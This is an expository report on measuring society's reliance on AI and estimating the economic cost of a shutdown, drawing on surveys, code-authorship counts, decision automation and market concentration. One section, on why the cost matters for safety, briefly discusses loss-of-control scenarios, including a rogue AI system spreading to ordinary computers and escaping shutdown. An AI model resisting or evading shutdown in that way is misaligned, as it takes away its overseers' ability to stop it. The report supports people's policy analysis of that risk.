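# Measuring society's reliance on AI and estimating the economic cost of shutting it down

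## What reliance, a shutdown and its cost mean

An economy relies on artificial intelligence (AI) to the extent that it would be worse off without it. AI includes the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents, as well as older machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from past data to screen payments or forecast demand. The practical question is what people would lose if a government or a company had to switch off some or all of these systems tomorrow, and how to estimate that loss. Economists have estimated the cost of electricity blackouts for decades, and much of their method also applies to AI. There are few direct estimates for AI. Figures on adoption are plentiful, but they don't measure this loss.

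### Use and reliance

*Use* is the share of firms, people, hours or tasks that involve AI. *Reliance* is the loss that would remain after AI disappeared and people switched to whatever else was available.

Heavy use of one chatbot doesn't imply much reliance on that particular chatbot, because someone who loses ChatGPT can open Google's Gemini a minute later. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. Some 81% of them used ChatGPT, 55% used Gemini, and the average user had 2.6 such products. People with several tools did not value AI significantly more than people with one, which weakly suggests that the tools stand in for each other.

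At the other extreme are systems that hardly anyone notices until they fail. PayPal filters out fraudulent direct debits before they reach the banks. In August 2025 that filter stopped working properly, unchecked debits went out alongside legitimate ones, and banks blocked payments. The German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung put the blocked sum at around €10 billion, according to the BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'*. A banking source told Reuters it was between hundreds of millions and billions of euros, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. Neither report identifies the technology inside the filter, though PayPal recommends machine learning for this kind of work in *Harnessing machine learning fraud detection technologies*. A shopper paying through PayPal would not report "using AI"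 in a survey, even though the payment depended on an automated check.

Electricity shows how large the gap can be. Nearly every business in Los Angeles uses it. *Business Interruption Impacts of a Terrorist Attack on the Electric Power System* (Rose, Oladosu and Liao, 2007) modelled a total blackout of the city and estimated that customers could reduce the disruption to their operations by as much as 86%. AI users might not be able to do as well. But multiplying the use of electricity by the value of the businesses using it would have overstated the loss several times over, and the same mistake is easy to make with AI.

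The test also works for a single person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, grades users' reliance partly by what happens when the tool is unavailable. Users at the bottom of the scale treat AI as one resource among many and function normally without it. Users higher up have difficulty functioning without it and feel distress, a difference that hours of use alone would not show.

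### The loss identity

A simple piece of bookkeeping turns reliance into a sum of money:

**Daily loss = (value of work done with AI × share of that value no fallback replaces) + knock-on losses − work caught up later**

or, in symbols, L = V × s + K − C.

V is best measured as *value added*. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis entry *value added* defines this as an industry's gross output minus its intermediate inputs, which are what it buys from other businesses and uses up. A translation agency that bills $1,000 a day and pays $300 of that to suppliers adds $700. Adding up everyone's sales instead would count the $300 twice. Payment volumes are an even worse measure. The €10 billion in the PayPal case was the value of payments that were held up, and most of the legitimate ones presumably went through later.

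The share s depends on the *fallback*, which is any other way of doing the work: another model, ordinary software, or people. A programmer who produces $1,000 of value a day with AI, and could produce $700 alone, has an s of 0.3. The share also has to include the cost of the fallback. If a firm keeps every order moving by paying $200 extra for temporary staff, it has still lost $200. Such costs can make up most of the loss. The USC Price School's *New research method provides deeper insights into the cost of power outages* describes a model in which a two-week blackout around Chicago costs the regional economy up to $17.1 billion. More than 70% of that came from coping measures such as generators and hotel stays, and the rest from the direct effects of the blackout.

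K covers losses to businesses and people further along the supply chain, such as a shop that uses no AI itself but cannot get deliveries because its wholesaler's ordering system is down. Rose and colleagues found that these indirect effects were moderate for power outages in Los Angeles, but whether the same is true for AI needs to be checked.

People tend to forget C. On February 25, 2025, a blackout cut off more than 90% of Chile's population for several hours. Gonzales, Ito and Reguant (2026), in *Zero Energy Day*, tracked daily card payments and tax records and found that economic activity fell by about 35% that day, with nearly half of the loss recovered over the next four days. Allowing for the recovery cut their estimate of the total loss from $70 million to $36 million. Sellers of durable or postponable goods caught up well, while sellers of perishable or time-sensitive ones mostly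 did not. Office work done with AI probably splits similarly between work that can be finished late, such as a consultant's report, and work that has to be done at the time, such as answering customer calls.

In an imaginary city, AI takes part in work worth $100 million of value added a day. All hosted general-purpose models (those that run on a provider's computers and reach customers over the internet) are shut down for one day. Fallbacks preserve 80% of the value, so s is 0.2 and the direct loss is $20 million. Firms elsewhere in the city lose another $5 million, and over the following week people make up $10 million of the missing work. The identity gives a loss of 20 + 5 − 10 = $15 million, which is the city's reliance on the models, compared with use of $100 million.

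The same formula covers both kinds of system described earlier. The popular chatbot has a large V, but its s is close to zero as long as rival chatbots are running. The fraud filter has a tiny V because checking a payment costs next to nothing, so almost all of the loss comes from K.

To avoid double counting, K must leave out the wholesaler's lost output if V already includes it. When a shutdown lasts more than a day, the total is a sum over days, and s, K and C change from day to day.

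### What kind of shutdown

These numbers can be interpreted only if it is clear what is being switched off. A *shutdown* is a deliberate withdrawal of AI systems (an unplanned loss of service is an *outage*). Four features describe a shutdown: its scope, its duration, the warning people get, and the substitutes they may use.

A shutdown could cover one model, one provider, all hosted general-purpose models, or all machine learning, including fraud filters and demand forecasts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers emergency shutdowns as small as a single data centre running a rogue system. At the other extreme it mentions, as a topic for research, cutting parts of the electrical grid in case such a system had spread to ordinary computers. Most of the cost of that measure would come from losing electricity rather than from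 losing AI.

A longer shutdown has two opposing effects. People find workarounds, so s falls, but backlogs also build up and K spreads. Catching up becomes harder too, because a firm can make up a lost day by working late but can hardly make up a lost quarter. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. For consumers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that losing AI for a year could cost more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month.

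Advance warning of a shutdown lets firms finish urgent jobs, line up staff and test their fallbacks, but they may not get any. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to disable two models abruptly, though its others stayed available (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Firms also differ in how prepared they are. In the Chicago surveys, 71% of large enterprises had some backup power, compared with 22% of small businesses. If small firms are as unprepared for losing AI as for losing power, a short-notice shutdown might hit them hardest.

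The cost of a shutdown may depend most on which substitutes are permitted. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime that bans the training of more powerful models but lets people keep running existing ones, and argues that this would reduce both the material and the political cost. If states did not trust each other's monitoring, they might have to power down their AI chips altogether and lose the economic benefit of running models on them. Both policies are commonly called "stopping AI", but the second would cost far more.

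The table recalculates the cost for the imaginary city, in millions of dollars a day, with one or two features changed at a time. The inputs are invented, so the results show only whether each feature would plausibly raise or lower the cost.

| Shutdown | V | s | K | C | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hosted general-purpose models, one day, no warning; models on firms' own machines allowed | 100 | 0.20 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
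| One provider only; rival providers allowed | 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| As in the first row, but for a month (average day) | 100 | 0.15 | 10 | 2 | 23 |
| As in the first row, with a week's warning | 100 | 0.15 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| As in the first row, but nobody may move work to another AI model | 100 | 0.30 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| All machine learning, including fraud filters and forecasting | 130 | 0.30 | 60 | 20 | 79 |

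The largest loss is about forty times the smallest, although V only triples. A figure for "the cost of turning off AI" is therefore close to useless if it leaves out the four features.

### Lost output and lost welfare

Value added measures what businesses produce and sell, but much AI use involves no sale. If a student would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot but gets it free, the student gains $30 a month, and none of that gain is counted in gross domestic product (GDP), the sum of value added across the economy. Economists call this gain *consumer surplus*, the most a person would pay for something minus what they actually pay. For something people already have, it is easier to ask about their *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which they would give it up.

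Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked users how much they would have to be paid to give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot "for one month starting tomorrow morning", with everything else still allowed. The average was $124.50 but the median was only about $11, so a minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total. Multiplied by 115 million adult users and twelve months, the average gives $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the same measure, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026. The survey's scope is narrower than it sounds, because respondents may not think of the AI inside search results or customer service when they name a price.

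GDP alone is an unreliable guide to how much worse off people are, because output can rise while welfare falls. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that natural disasters can raise GDP, since repairs and clean-up count as production. A shutdown could also raise GDP slightly if firms hired temporary staff to do by hand what software had done for almost nothing. But coping measures can also lower GDP, as they did at the regional level in the Chicago model.

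Adding lost value added to lost consumer surplus overcounts the cost of a shutdown. Nearly half of the survey's respondents used AI for work, and those who did valued it more, so part of the compensation they said they would need is probably business output that value added already counts. A full estimate has to separate private use from work use before adding the two losses.

### Why the cost matters for safety

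Loss-of-control researchers study situations in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Much of their work concerns technical means of stopping one, but an official with a working off switch may still decline to use it because of the cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about organisations that keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. On this account, control depends on whether an organisation can reverse its delegation in practice, more than on whether it has a nominal right to do so.

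Suppose officials see a 2% chance that a system will cause $500 billion of damage, and a shutdown would remove that risk. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a shutdown costing $1 billion is an easy decision and one costing $15 billion is not justified. A shutdown costing $8 billion is still justified, but the $8 billion is certain and falls on identifiable people this month, while experts dispute the 2%. This last case is the worrying one, and it becomes more common if the cost grows with adoption. Barnett expects the most visible costs of restraint to rise as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, even though he thinks the risks of carrying on would probably outweigh them. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) expect economic and strategic pressure to keep pushing AI into high-stakes settings, where s and K are likely to be largest.

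This is not inevitable. Independent fallbacks, people who still know how to do the work and rehearsed transitions all reduce the cost, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges. An inflated estimate of the cost would also discourage a shutdown that ought to happen, so careful estimates are as valuable to safety when they are low as when they are high.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. To detect this, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. They add that limits on AI usually sacrifice some value, and that the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get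 around them.

The proposed metrics relate mostly to V. A company might let AI choose all its suppliers but still be able to hand the job back to its purchasing department within a day. Another might use AI in the same way but have closed its purchasing department years ago. Both would score the same on the fraction of decisions made by AI, but only the second would be in serious trouble if the AI were shut down.

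## Counting the work, code, decisions and services that pass through AI

Estimating V, the value of the work done with AI, starts with counting that work, and every count is a fraction. The numerator is what involves AI, such as firms that used it in the past two weeks or hours people spent with it. The denominator is the whole group, such as all firms or all hours worked. Analysts choose both, and their choices often change the result more than a year of actual growth in AI use does.

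An imaginary town has 100 firms. One employs 1,000 people and the other 99 employ ten each. The big firm and nine of the small ones use AI, and in those ten firms one worker in five uses it personally, for five hours of a 40-hour week. Four measures of the town's AI use are then all correct: 10% of firms use it, 55% of employees work at a firm that uses it, 11% of workers use it themselves, and 1.4% of work hours involve it.

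Real figures vary about as much. In September 2026, about 24% of US businesses with employees told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results kept by the consultancy Kent Applied. In the same month, more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The spending figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate card issuer. If so, it is a share of Ramp's customers, who are probably not typical businesses.

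### Surveys of firms, workers and executives

The Census figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau draws a sample of 1.2 million businesses and contacts 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each is surveyed about every 12 weeks. Around 20,000 responded in each round in late 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve comparison of three surveys. About 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of that year.

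That 18% counts every firm equally, regardless of size. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed a supplement to the survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. They also found 18% of firms using AI, but 32% when they weighted each firm by its number of employees. The weighted figure is higher because large firms use AI more and employ most people. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms and employ 27% of workers, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% and employ 56%.

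*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the software developer Willison, charts AI use by firm size, averaged over the six surveys to early October 2026. Use ranged from 21% to 24% in the size classes below 50 employees and reached 40.7% in firms with at least 250. Weighting these rates by Allen's employment shares gives a rough update of the weighted figure, about 34%, compared with 23% of firms over the same six surveys. The same method gives only about 26% for the previous winter, when the published figure was 32%, so it seems to underestimate. The true weighted figure for October was probably nearer 40%.

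Surveying workers avoids having to decide how much one user in a big firm should count. The Real-Time Population Survey polls about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online each quarter. It covers only generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video from a prompt. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025 and 45% in May 2026.

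The latest figure in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* is 40.5% for August 2026. This may reflect a narrower measure rather than a fall in adoption. The same page puts adoption at work at about 44%, and 40.5% is close to the share of workers who used generative AI for work in the past week. That share was 39.2% in the second quarter, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

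Executives report far more AI use than either group does. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior leaders about AI use in its November 2025 Survey of Business Uncertainty. Their answers imply that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI, and 54% at firms that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI.

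Allen attributes much of the gap between 18% and 78% to sampling and weighting, but weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points. Most of the rest probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. The Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks, and about a tenth of its respondents in late 2025 did not know the answer. Allen suggests that Census respondents may also think the question refers to substantial use, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure.

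Agreement between surveys can mislead too. Bonney and colleagues found that workers use AI for tasks in 23% of firms, or 41% when firms are weighted by employment. In the worker survey that November, the share of workers using AI was also 41%. But the weighted figure counts all of a firm's staff even if only a tenth of them use AI, so it should be well above the share of individual workers who do. The match suggests that firms miss some of their employees' AI use.

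In estimating the cost of a shutdown, the executive figure is best treated as a rough ceiling on how many people have AI somewhere in their workplace. The worker figure is closer to V, though it counts a lawyer and a cashier equally. Allen reports that generative AI use in November 2025 was highest in finance (63% of workers) and professional services (62%). Both sectors also produce more per employee than the other service sectors in the comparison, so AI's share of value added is probably higher than its share of work hours.

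### Why the Census series cannot be joined

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". From November 17, 2025, it asked about use "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

The effect was large. Willison's chart shows about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees using AI in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026. Joining the two lines would make it look as if use by large firms had more than doubled in five months.

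Multiplying the old series by a constant, a common way to make it meet the new one, fails here because the jump differed so much between industries. Allen reports that the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services (10.6 percentage points) and by 159% in manufacturing (7.5 points). The multiplier would have to be about 1.5 for professional services and 2.6 for manufacturing, so no single number fits both. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* also records that the bureau collected no data during the federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 13, 2025. Some of the jump was real growth during that gap, but nobody can say how much.

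Comparisons are much more reliable when the question's wording stays the same. Under the old question, adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, an increase of 3.9 points. Under the new one, it rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey ending October 4, 2026, an increase of about 42% in under eleven months. The bureau draws a new sample every summer, which can also shift the figures slightly.

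The wording changed again when an executive order led the bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in surveys it sent from October 19, 2026, with a note that SI was "formerly referred to as" AI. The first two readings after the change were 24.2% and 25.0%. The initial drop of 0.4 points was smaller than some earlier fluctuations (the rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in early February), so the new name has not obviously changed how many firms say yes.

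The new name may have confused some firms. The share answering "do not know" reached 13.9%, up from 10–11% in late 2025, though IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) stresses that nobody has established a link to the new name. Whether these answers count in the denominator also changes the adoption rate. If 25% of firms say yes and 13.9% don't know, then 29% of the firms that do know say they use AI. It would be best to plot the three wordings as separate lines and report the "do not know" share beside each.

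### From users to hours and tasks

Hours of use distinguish a person who works with a chatbot all day from one who asks it a single question a week, though both count as users. According to the FRED Blog, generative AI assisted 4.1% of all US work hours in 2024 and 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's tracker gives 5.3% for August 2026, which may reflect a different definition, a real dip or sampling noise. Executives seem to be light users, averaging 1.5 hours a week in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

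Depth and breadth of use can also change separately. The share of US adults who use AI almost daily rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to polling by the research group Epoch AI and Ipsos (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). Bick and colleagues found that the average weekly hours people spend using generative AI for work barely changed among those who use it for work, but that hours of use outside work increased somewhat, so part of the new daily use may be private.

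The most useful question in the worker survey is close to a question about a shutdown. People who used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week report how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, as Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The answers imply savings of 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The tracker's figure for August 2026 is 2.1%.

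These numbers give a first, crude value for s, the share of the work that no fallback replaces. If all the savings come from the assisted hours, work that took 6.3 hours with AI would have taken 6.3 + 2.2 = 8.5 hours without it. If people cannot work longer, they lose 2.2 ÷ 8.5, or about 26%, of that work, so s is about 0.26 when the only fallback is working unaided. The August figures give 0.28.

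The estimate could be too high or too low. Respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. The top answer is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saves five hours gives the same answer as someone who saves twenty. Someone who would never have written a report without AI also did not save the hours that writing it by hand would have taken.

Bick and colleagues measured generative AI use task by task. Workers can't be asked about thousands of tasks, so each worker typed in a job title, which the researchers matched to a standard occupation. The worker then saw the ten most important activities for that occupation, taken from O*NET, a US government database of jobs. The worker ticked the activities that were part of the job and then those that generative AI regularly helped with. Four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 covered about 13,900 employed people,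 who ticked 4.7 activities on average.

They describe the result as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but only about one occupation in six exceeded 70%. Two in five tasks had adoption above 20%, and none exceeded 70%. The highest rates were 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information and for preparing research reports. Adoption was zero for several kinds of physical work, such as driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients. Individual rates can be noisy because some are based on as few as 20 respondents. The 61% rate for construction equipment operators is doubtful.

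This pattern is mildly reassuring about reliance. If no task has more than 70% adoption, at least 30% of the people who do each task still manage it without regular help from generative AI. They could show colleagues how, although they would not have time to do everyone's work. People doing the same task also differ widely in whether they use generative AI for it. The task explains only 11% of the variation in use, while the task and the worker's identity together explain 44%.

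The paper also supplies a formula that turns such counts into an economic effect:

**Productivity gain = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of all work × the share of workers who use AI for it × the gain for those who do)**

If report writing were 2% of all work, half of report writers used AI, and AI made each of them 20% more productive, AI would add 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2% to output. The same formula estimates the immediate direct loss from shutting AI down, provided people can still work the old way.

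AI companies also publish counts that sort samples of real conversations by task. These logs are large and don't depend on people's memory, but they leave out people who don't use the product. A task's share of conversations also depends on how common the task is and how many messages it takes, as well as on how many workers use AI for it. Conversations are also hard to sort by task. More than 15% of those in OpenAI's data fall under editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose O*NET entry includes that task. A lawyer's request to polish a contract is probably counted there. The correlation between task shares is below 0.4 for every pair of sources among the survey and the logs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Logs are therefore a poor guide to which occupations would suffer in a shutdown.

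Both methods largely miss AI that people don't notice. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound for this reason, and their question leaves out older machine learning.

### Code

People have tried harder to count AI's output directly in software than in any other field. Bick and colleagues find that 81% of computer programmers and 79% of software developers use generative AI at work. These shares do not measure how much of the code AI writes, but there are three common ways to find out.

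One way to measure how much code AI writes is to train a classifier, a program that judges from the style of a piece of code whether a person or an AI wrote it. Daniotti and colleagues did this in *Who Is Using AI to Code?* for Python code on GitHub, the largest public site for sharing software. They estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) that US contributors added at the end of 2024. The estimate is out of date, since today's coding agents hardly existed then. It also leaves out private code, which is what most companies write, and every language except Python.

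Classifiers miss some AI-written code and wrongly flag some human code, and these errors don't cancel. If a classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, it will measure a true share of 10% as 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5% = 13.5%, and a true share of 80% as 73%. An analyst who knows both rates can recover the true share by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured share, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. But the rates change whenever a new model writes in a new style or people edit its output more heavily, so a classifier's calibration gets worse over time.

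Counting labels is a simpler method. Some coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, add a line to each commit (a saved batch of changes) naming the AI as co-author. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at about 4% in February 2026. A label is good evidence that the tool took part, but users can turn it off, and many tools never add one. A label also marks the whole commit, even if a person wrote most of it. The 4% figure is consistent with the 29% figure because it covers a single product and counts commits instead of functions.

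Companies can see their private code, and their figures are the highest. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors in early 2026 that coding agents wrote about half of its code and that its engineers then reviewed it. These percentages depend heavily on what each company counts. In 2024 Google's researchers described a measure that divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones they typed by hand, excluding pasted text. Counting lines, or finished changes with any AI involvement, will give a different percentage for the same work. Firms that sell AI also benefit from a high number. All these figures are months old, and the shares have probably risen since.

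Even a perfect count of AI-written code would not measure reliance, because code keeps running without its author. If AI wrote half of a bank's new code this year and then disappeared, the bank's systems would still work the next morning, but the bank would write and repair software more slowly. The slowdown would depend on how well its engineers understood the AI's code, and they are less likely to understand it as people review less of it. A better measure would divide the amount of changed code that no person has read by the amount of code the bank still has to maintain.

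### Decisions

The last section described Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. That requires defining "makes." AI can advise, as when a doctor asks a chatbot about a diagnosis and then decides. It can decide subject to human approval, as when software marks an insurance claim for refusal and an employee confirms it. Or it can decide alone, as when software declines a card payment before any person has seen it.

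Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications. Software settles 600 without human involvement, recommends an answer on 300 that an employee then confirms or changes, and plays no part in the other 100. AI makes 60% of the decisions if only the automatic ones count, or 90% if recommendations count too. If large loans always go to an employee, the 600 might account for only 20% of the money lent. These 600 matter most in a shutdown because no employees are in place to decide them. But if employees confirm 299 of the 300 recommendations after a few seconds each, they may be no better prepared to decide those applications alone than to decide the 600. It would therefore help to record how often reviewers disagree with the software and how long they take.

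The Census, worker and executive surveys do not count decisions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* comes closest, finding that 66% of firms using AI use it only to augment tasks. This suggests that most of these firms use AI to advise on decisions rather than make them, but it doesn't show what share of decisions AI makes, because one payment company can automate more decisions in a day than thousands of small firms make in a year.

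Lending has the clearest figures. Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, reported in 2025 that roughly nine in ten loans on its platform went from application to funding with no human involvement on its side. That share excludes rejected applications, and Upstart is far more automated than a typical bank. US law requires most mortgage lenders to report which automated underwriting system they used on each application. These reports could support a national count, but such a system may use fixed rules rather than machine learning, and the public files omit its recommendations.

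The largest figure for hiring comes from a lawsuit alleging that the recruitment software company Workday sells screening tools that discriminate. A 2025 court order in the case cites Workday's statement that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software over the period at issue. This figure is also the hardest to interpret, because an unknown fraction of the rejections involved an AI recommendation and employers made many of the decisions themselves. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits with the number of applicants assessed, but the rule applies only there and only to tools that fit its definition.

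A 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state regulators, found that 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning in some form. That share would include insurers that use it to sort mail as well as those that use it to refuse claims. There seems to be no national count of the claims that AI approves or refuses, with or without human sign-off.

The gap between the share of firms using AI and the share of workers using it for decisions is especially wide in health care. In the survey ending October 4, 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses said they used AI. But only 4.2% of workers who evaluate the condition of patients or clients regularly used generative AI to do so, according to Bick and colleagues. The figure was 4.9% for prescribing treatments or devices and 14.3% for ordering tests or procedures. Much of the sector's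 AI use is probably in paperwork and scheduling. These rates exclude older machine learning, such as software that flags suspicious scans, and cover only AI that advises workers.

The data are weakest for public benefits. There appears to be no national count of benefit decisions that AI makes or recommends. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems, but the entries do not show how many people's claims each system decides, and states run much of the benefits system.

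Reporting all three categories is feasible. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms above a certain size must explain each removal or restriction of content in a public database and record whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. A benefits agency or insurer could add the same field to its records at little cost. The field would still need to distinguish machine learning from simple rules, since the rules would keep running after an AI shutdown.

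### Essential services

For some services, share of GDP is a poor measure of the harm their failure would cause. Water supply and emergency dispatch are small industries, but a day without them would be a disaster. It makes more sense to list such services and record what would happen to each if AI were shut down.

Governments already have suitable lists. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has identified 55 "national critical functions", such as supplying water, generating electricity and providing medical care. Each function is too broad to assess as a whole, so an analyst would divide it into services with an identifiable operator. Medical care, for instance, would include ambulance dispatch, drug supply and reading emergency scans.

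The operator would then answer these questions for each service. Does any AI system take part, including one inside a supplier's product? Does it advise, decide with sign-off or decide alone? If it disappeared without warning, would the service continue, slow down or stop, and after how long? What would staff do instead, and have they ever tried it? The last answer should have its own column, because an untested fallback may not work.

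A service should count as stopped if it can physically run but nobody dares to use it, like the PayPal debits that banks blocked. The same register could also produce quite different results for different lengths of shutdown. A hospital, for example, might manage without demand forecasts for a week but run short of blood after a month.

The register should name the services and give the number of people each one serves. Suppose a city lists 50 essential services and finds that, without AI, two would stop within an hour, another four would stop within a week, and fifteen would slow down. The city could report that 12% of its essential services depend on AI to keep going, but officials also need to know whether those six include emergency dispatch or only services like library reservations.

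European finance comes closest to having such a register. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to list their contracts with technology suppliers. For suppliers behind critical functions, firms must also record how easily they could replace the supplier and how serious losing the service would be. The standard form has no separate category for AI, so regulators would need to do more work to identify the AI contracts. No country seems to publish a list of essential services that would stop without AI, so the part of K with the most serious consequences is almost unmeasured.

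### The indicators side by side

| Indicator | Source | Latest value | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | 25.0% (to November 1, 2026) | Tiny firms dominate; two changes of wording |
| The same, weighted by employment | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | 32% (November 2025 to January 2026) | Counts all staff of a firm, even if few use AI |
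| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI | Survey of Business Uncertainty, from Allen | 78% (November 2025) | Executives may overstate use |
| Businesses paying for AI | FRED Blog | Over half (September 2026) | Probably one card company's customers |
| Workers using generative AI for work | Bick and colleagues | 45% (May 2026) | Misses AI that workers don't notice |
| Work hours with generative AI | Harvard University | 5.3% (August 2026) | Relies on memory; earlier reading was higher |
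| Work hours saved | Harvard University | 2.1% (August 2026) | Guesswork; cannot distinguish the heaviest users |
| Tasks with adoption above 20% | Bick and colleagues | Two in five (August 2025 to May 2026) | Only ten tasks per occupation |
| AI-written Python functions, US | Daniotti and colleagues | 29% (end of 2024) | Public code only; out of date |
| Public commits with a Claude Code label | SemiAnalysis | 4% (February 2026) | One product; users can remove the label |
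| AI-written code at Alphabet | Alphabet | About half (early 2026) | The company chooses the definition |
| Loans completed without human involvement | Upstart | About nine in ten (2025) | One unusually automated lender; omits rejections |
| Job applications rejected through one firm's software | Workday | 1.1 billion (2025 court order) | Includes rejections that involved no AI |
| Health insurers using AI | National Association of Insurance Commissioners | 84% (2025) | Counts insurers, not decisions |
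| Workers using generative AI to evaluate patients or clients | Bick and colleagues | 4.2% (August 2025 to May 2026) | Omits older machine learning |
| Benefit decisions made by AI | No national count found | None | Inventories list systems, not decisions |
| Essential services that would stop without AI | No national register found | None | Suppliers' AI is hard to see |

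## Measuring how few providers AI depends on

These counts don't show how many AI providers the work depends on. If all the firms using AI rent it from one provider, a single failure or government order could stop all of their AI work, whereas the same event would stop about a tenth of it if they spread the work evenly over ten unconnected providers. Concentration also affects s, because a firm's best fallback is often a rival provider's model.

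### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the providers' market shares:

**HHI = m₁² + m₂² + … + mₙ²**

where each m is one provider's share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal providers score 1,000. The merger guidelines that US competition authorities issued in 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The index also has a direct meaning for outages. Pick an hour of AI use at random and suppose its provider fails. On average, the fraction of all use that stops with it is the HHI divided by 10,000.

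Complete sets of market shares are scarce. Aigazine reports that Anthropic had about 40% of enterprise use in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. The squares of these shares add up to 2,834, and the remaining 4% can add at most 16. This makes the market about as concentrated as one with 3.5 equal providers.

Other ways of measuring shares give different answers, including a different leader:

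| What the shares measure | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Production use by enterprises, mid-2025 | Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9%, DeepSeek 1% | 2,131 to 2,300 |
| Large companies' spending on models, expected for 2026 | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 3,457 to 3,578 |
| US consumers' use of AI products, March 2026 | ChatGPT 31%, Gemini 21% | about 1,400 to 2,300 |

The ranges allow for providers that the sources don't list. The first row comes from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, and the second from a survey by another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), as reported by The Decoder. The third is calculated from the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In that survey, 81% of users had ChatGPT and the average user had 2.6 products, so ChatGPT accounted for 81 ÷ 260 = 31% of all user-product pairs. The top of the third row's range assumes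 that no unlisted product was more popular than Gemini.

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each firm's survey ranks the company it invested in first. Bias is one possible reason, and another is that a16z polled only 100 executives, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. The size of a provider's lead also depends on what is measured. In a16z's sample, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, a ratio of less than two to one, but the companies expected to spend almost three times as much on OpenAI as on Anthropic in 2026.

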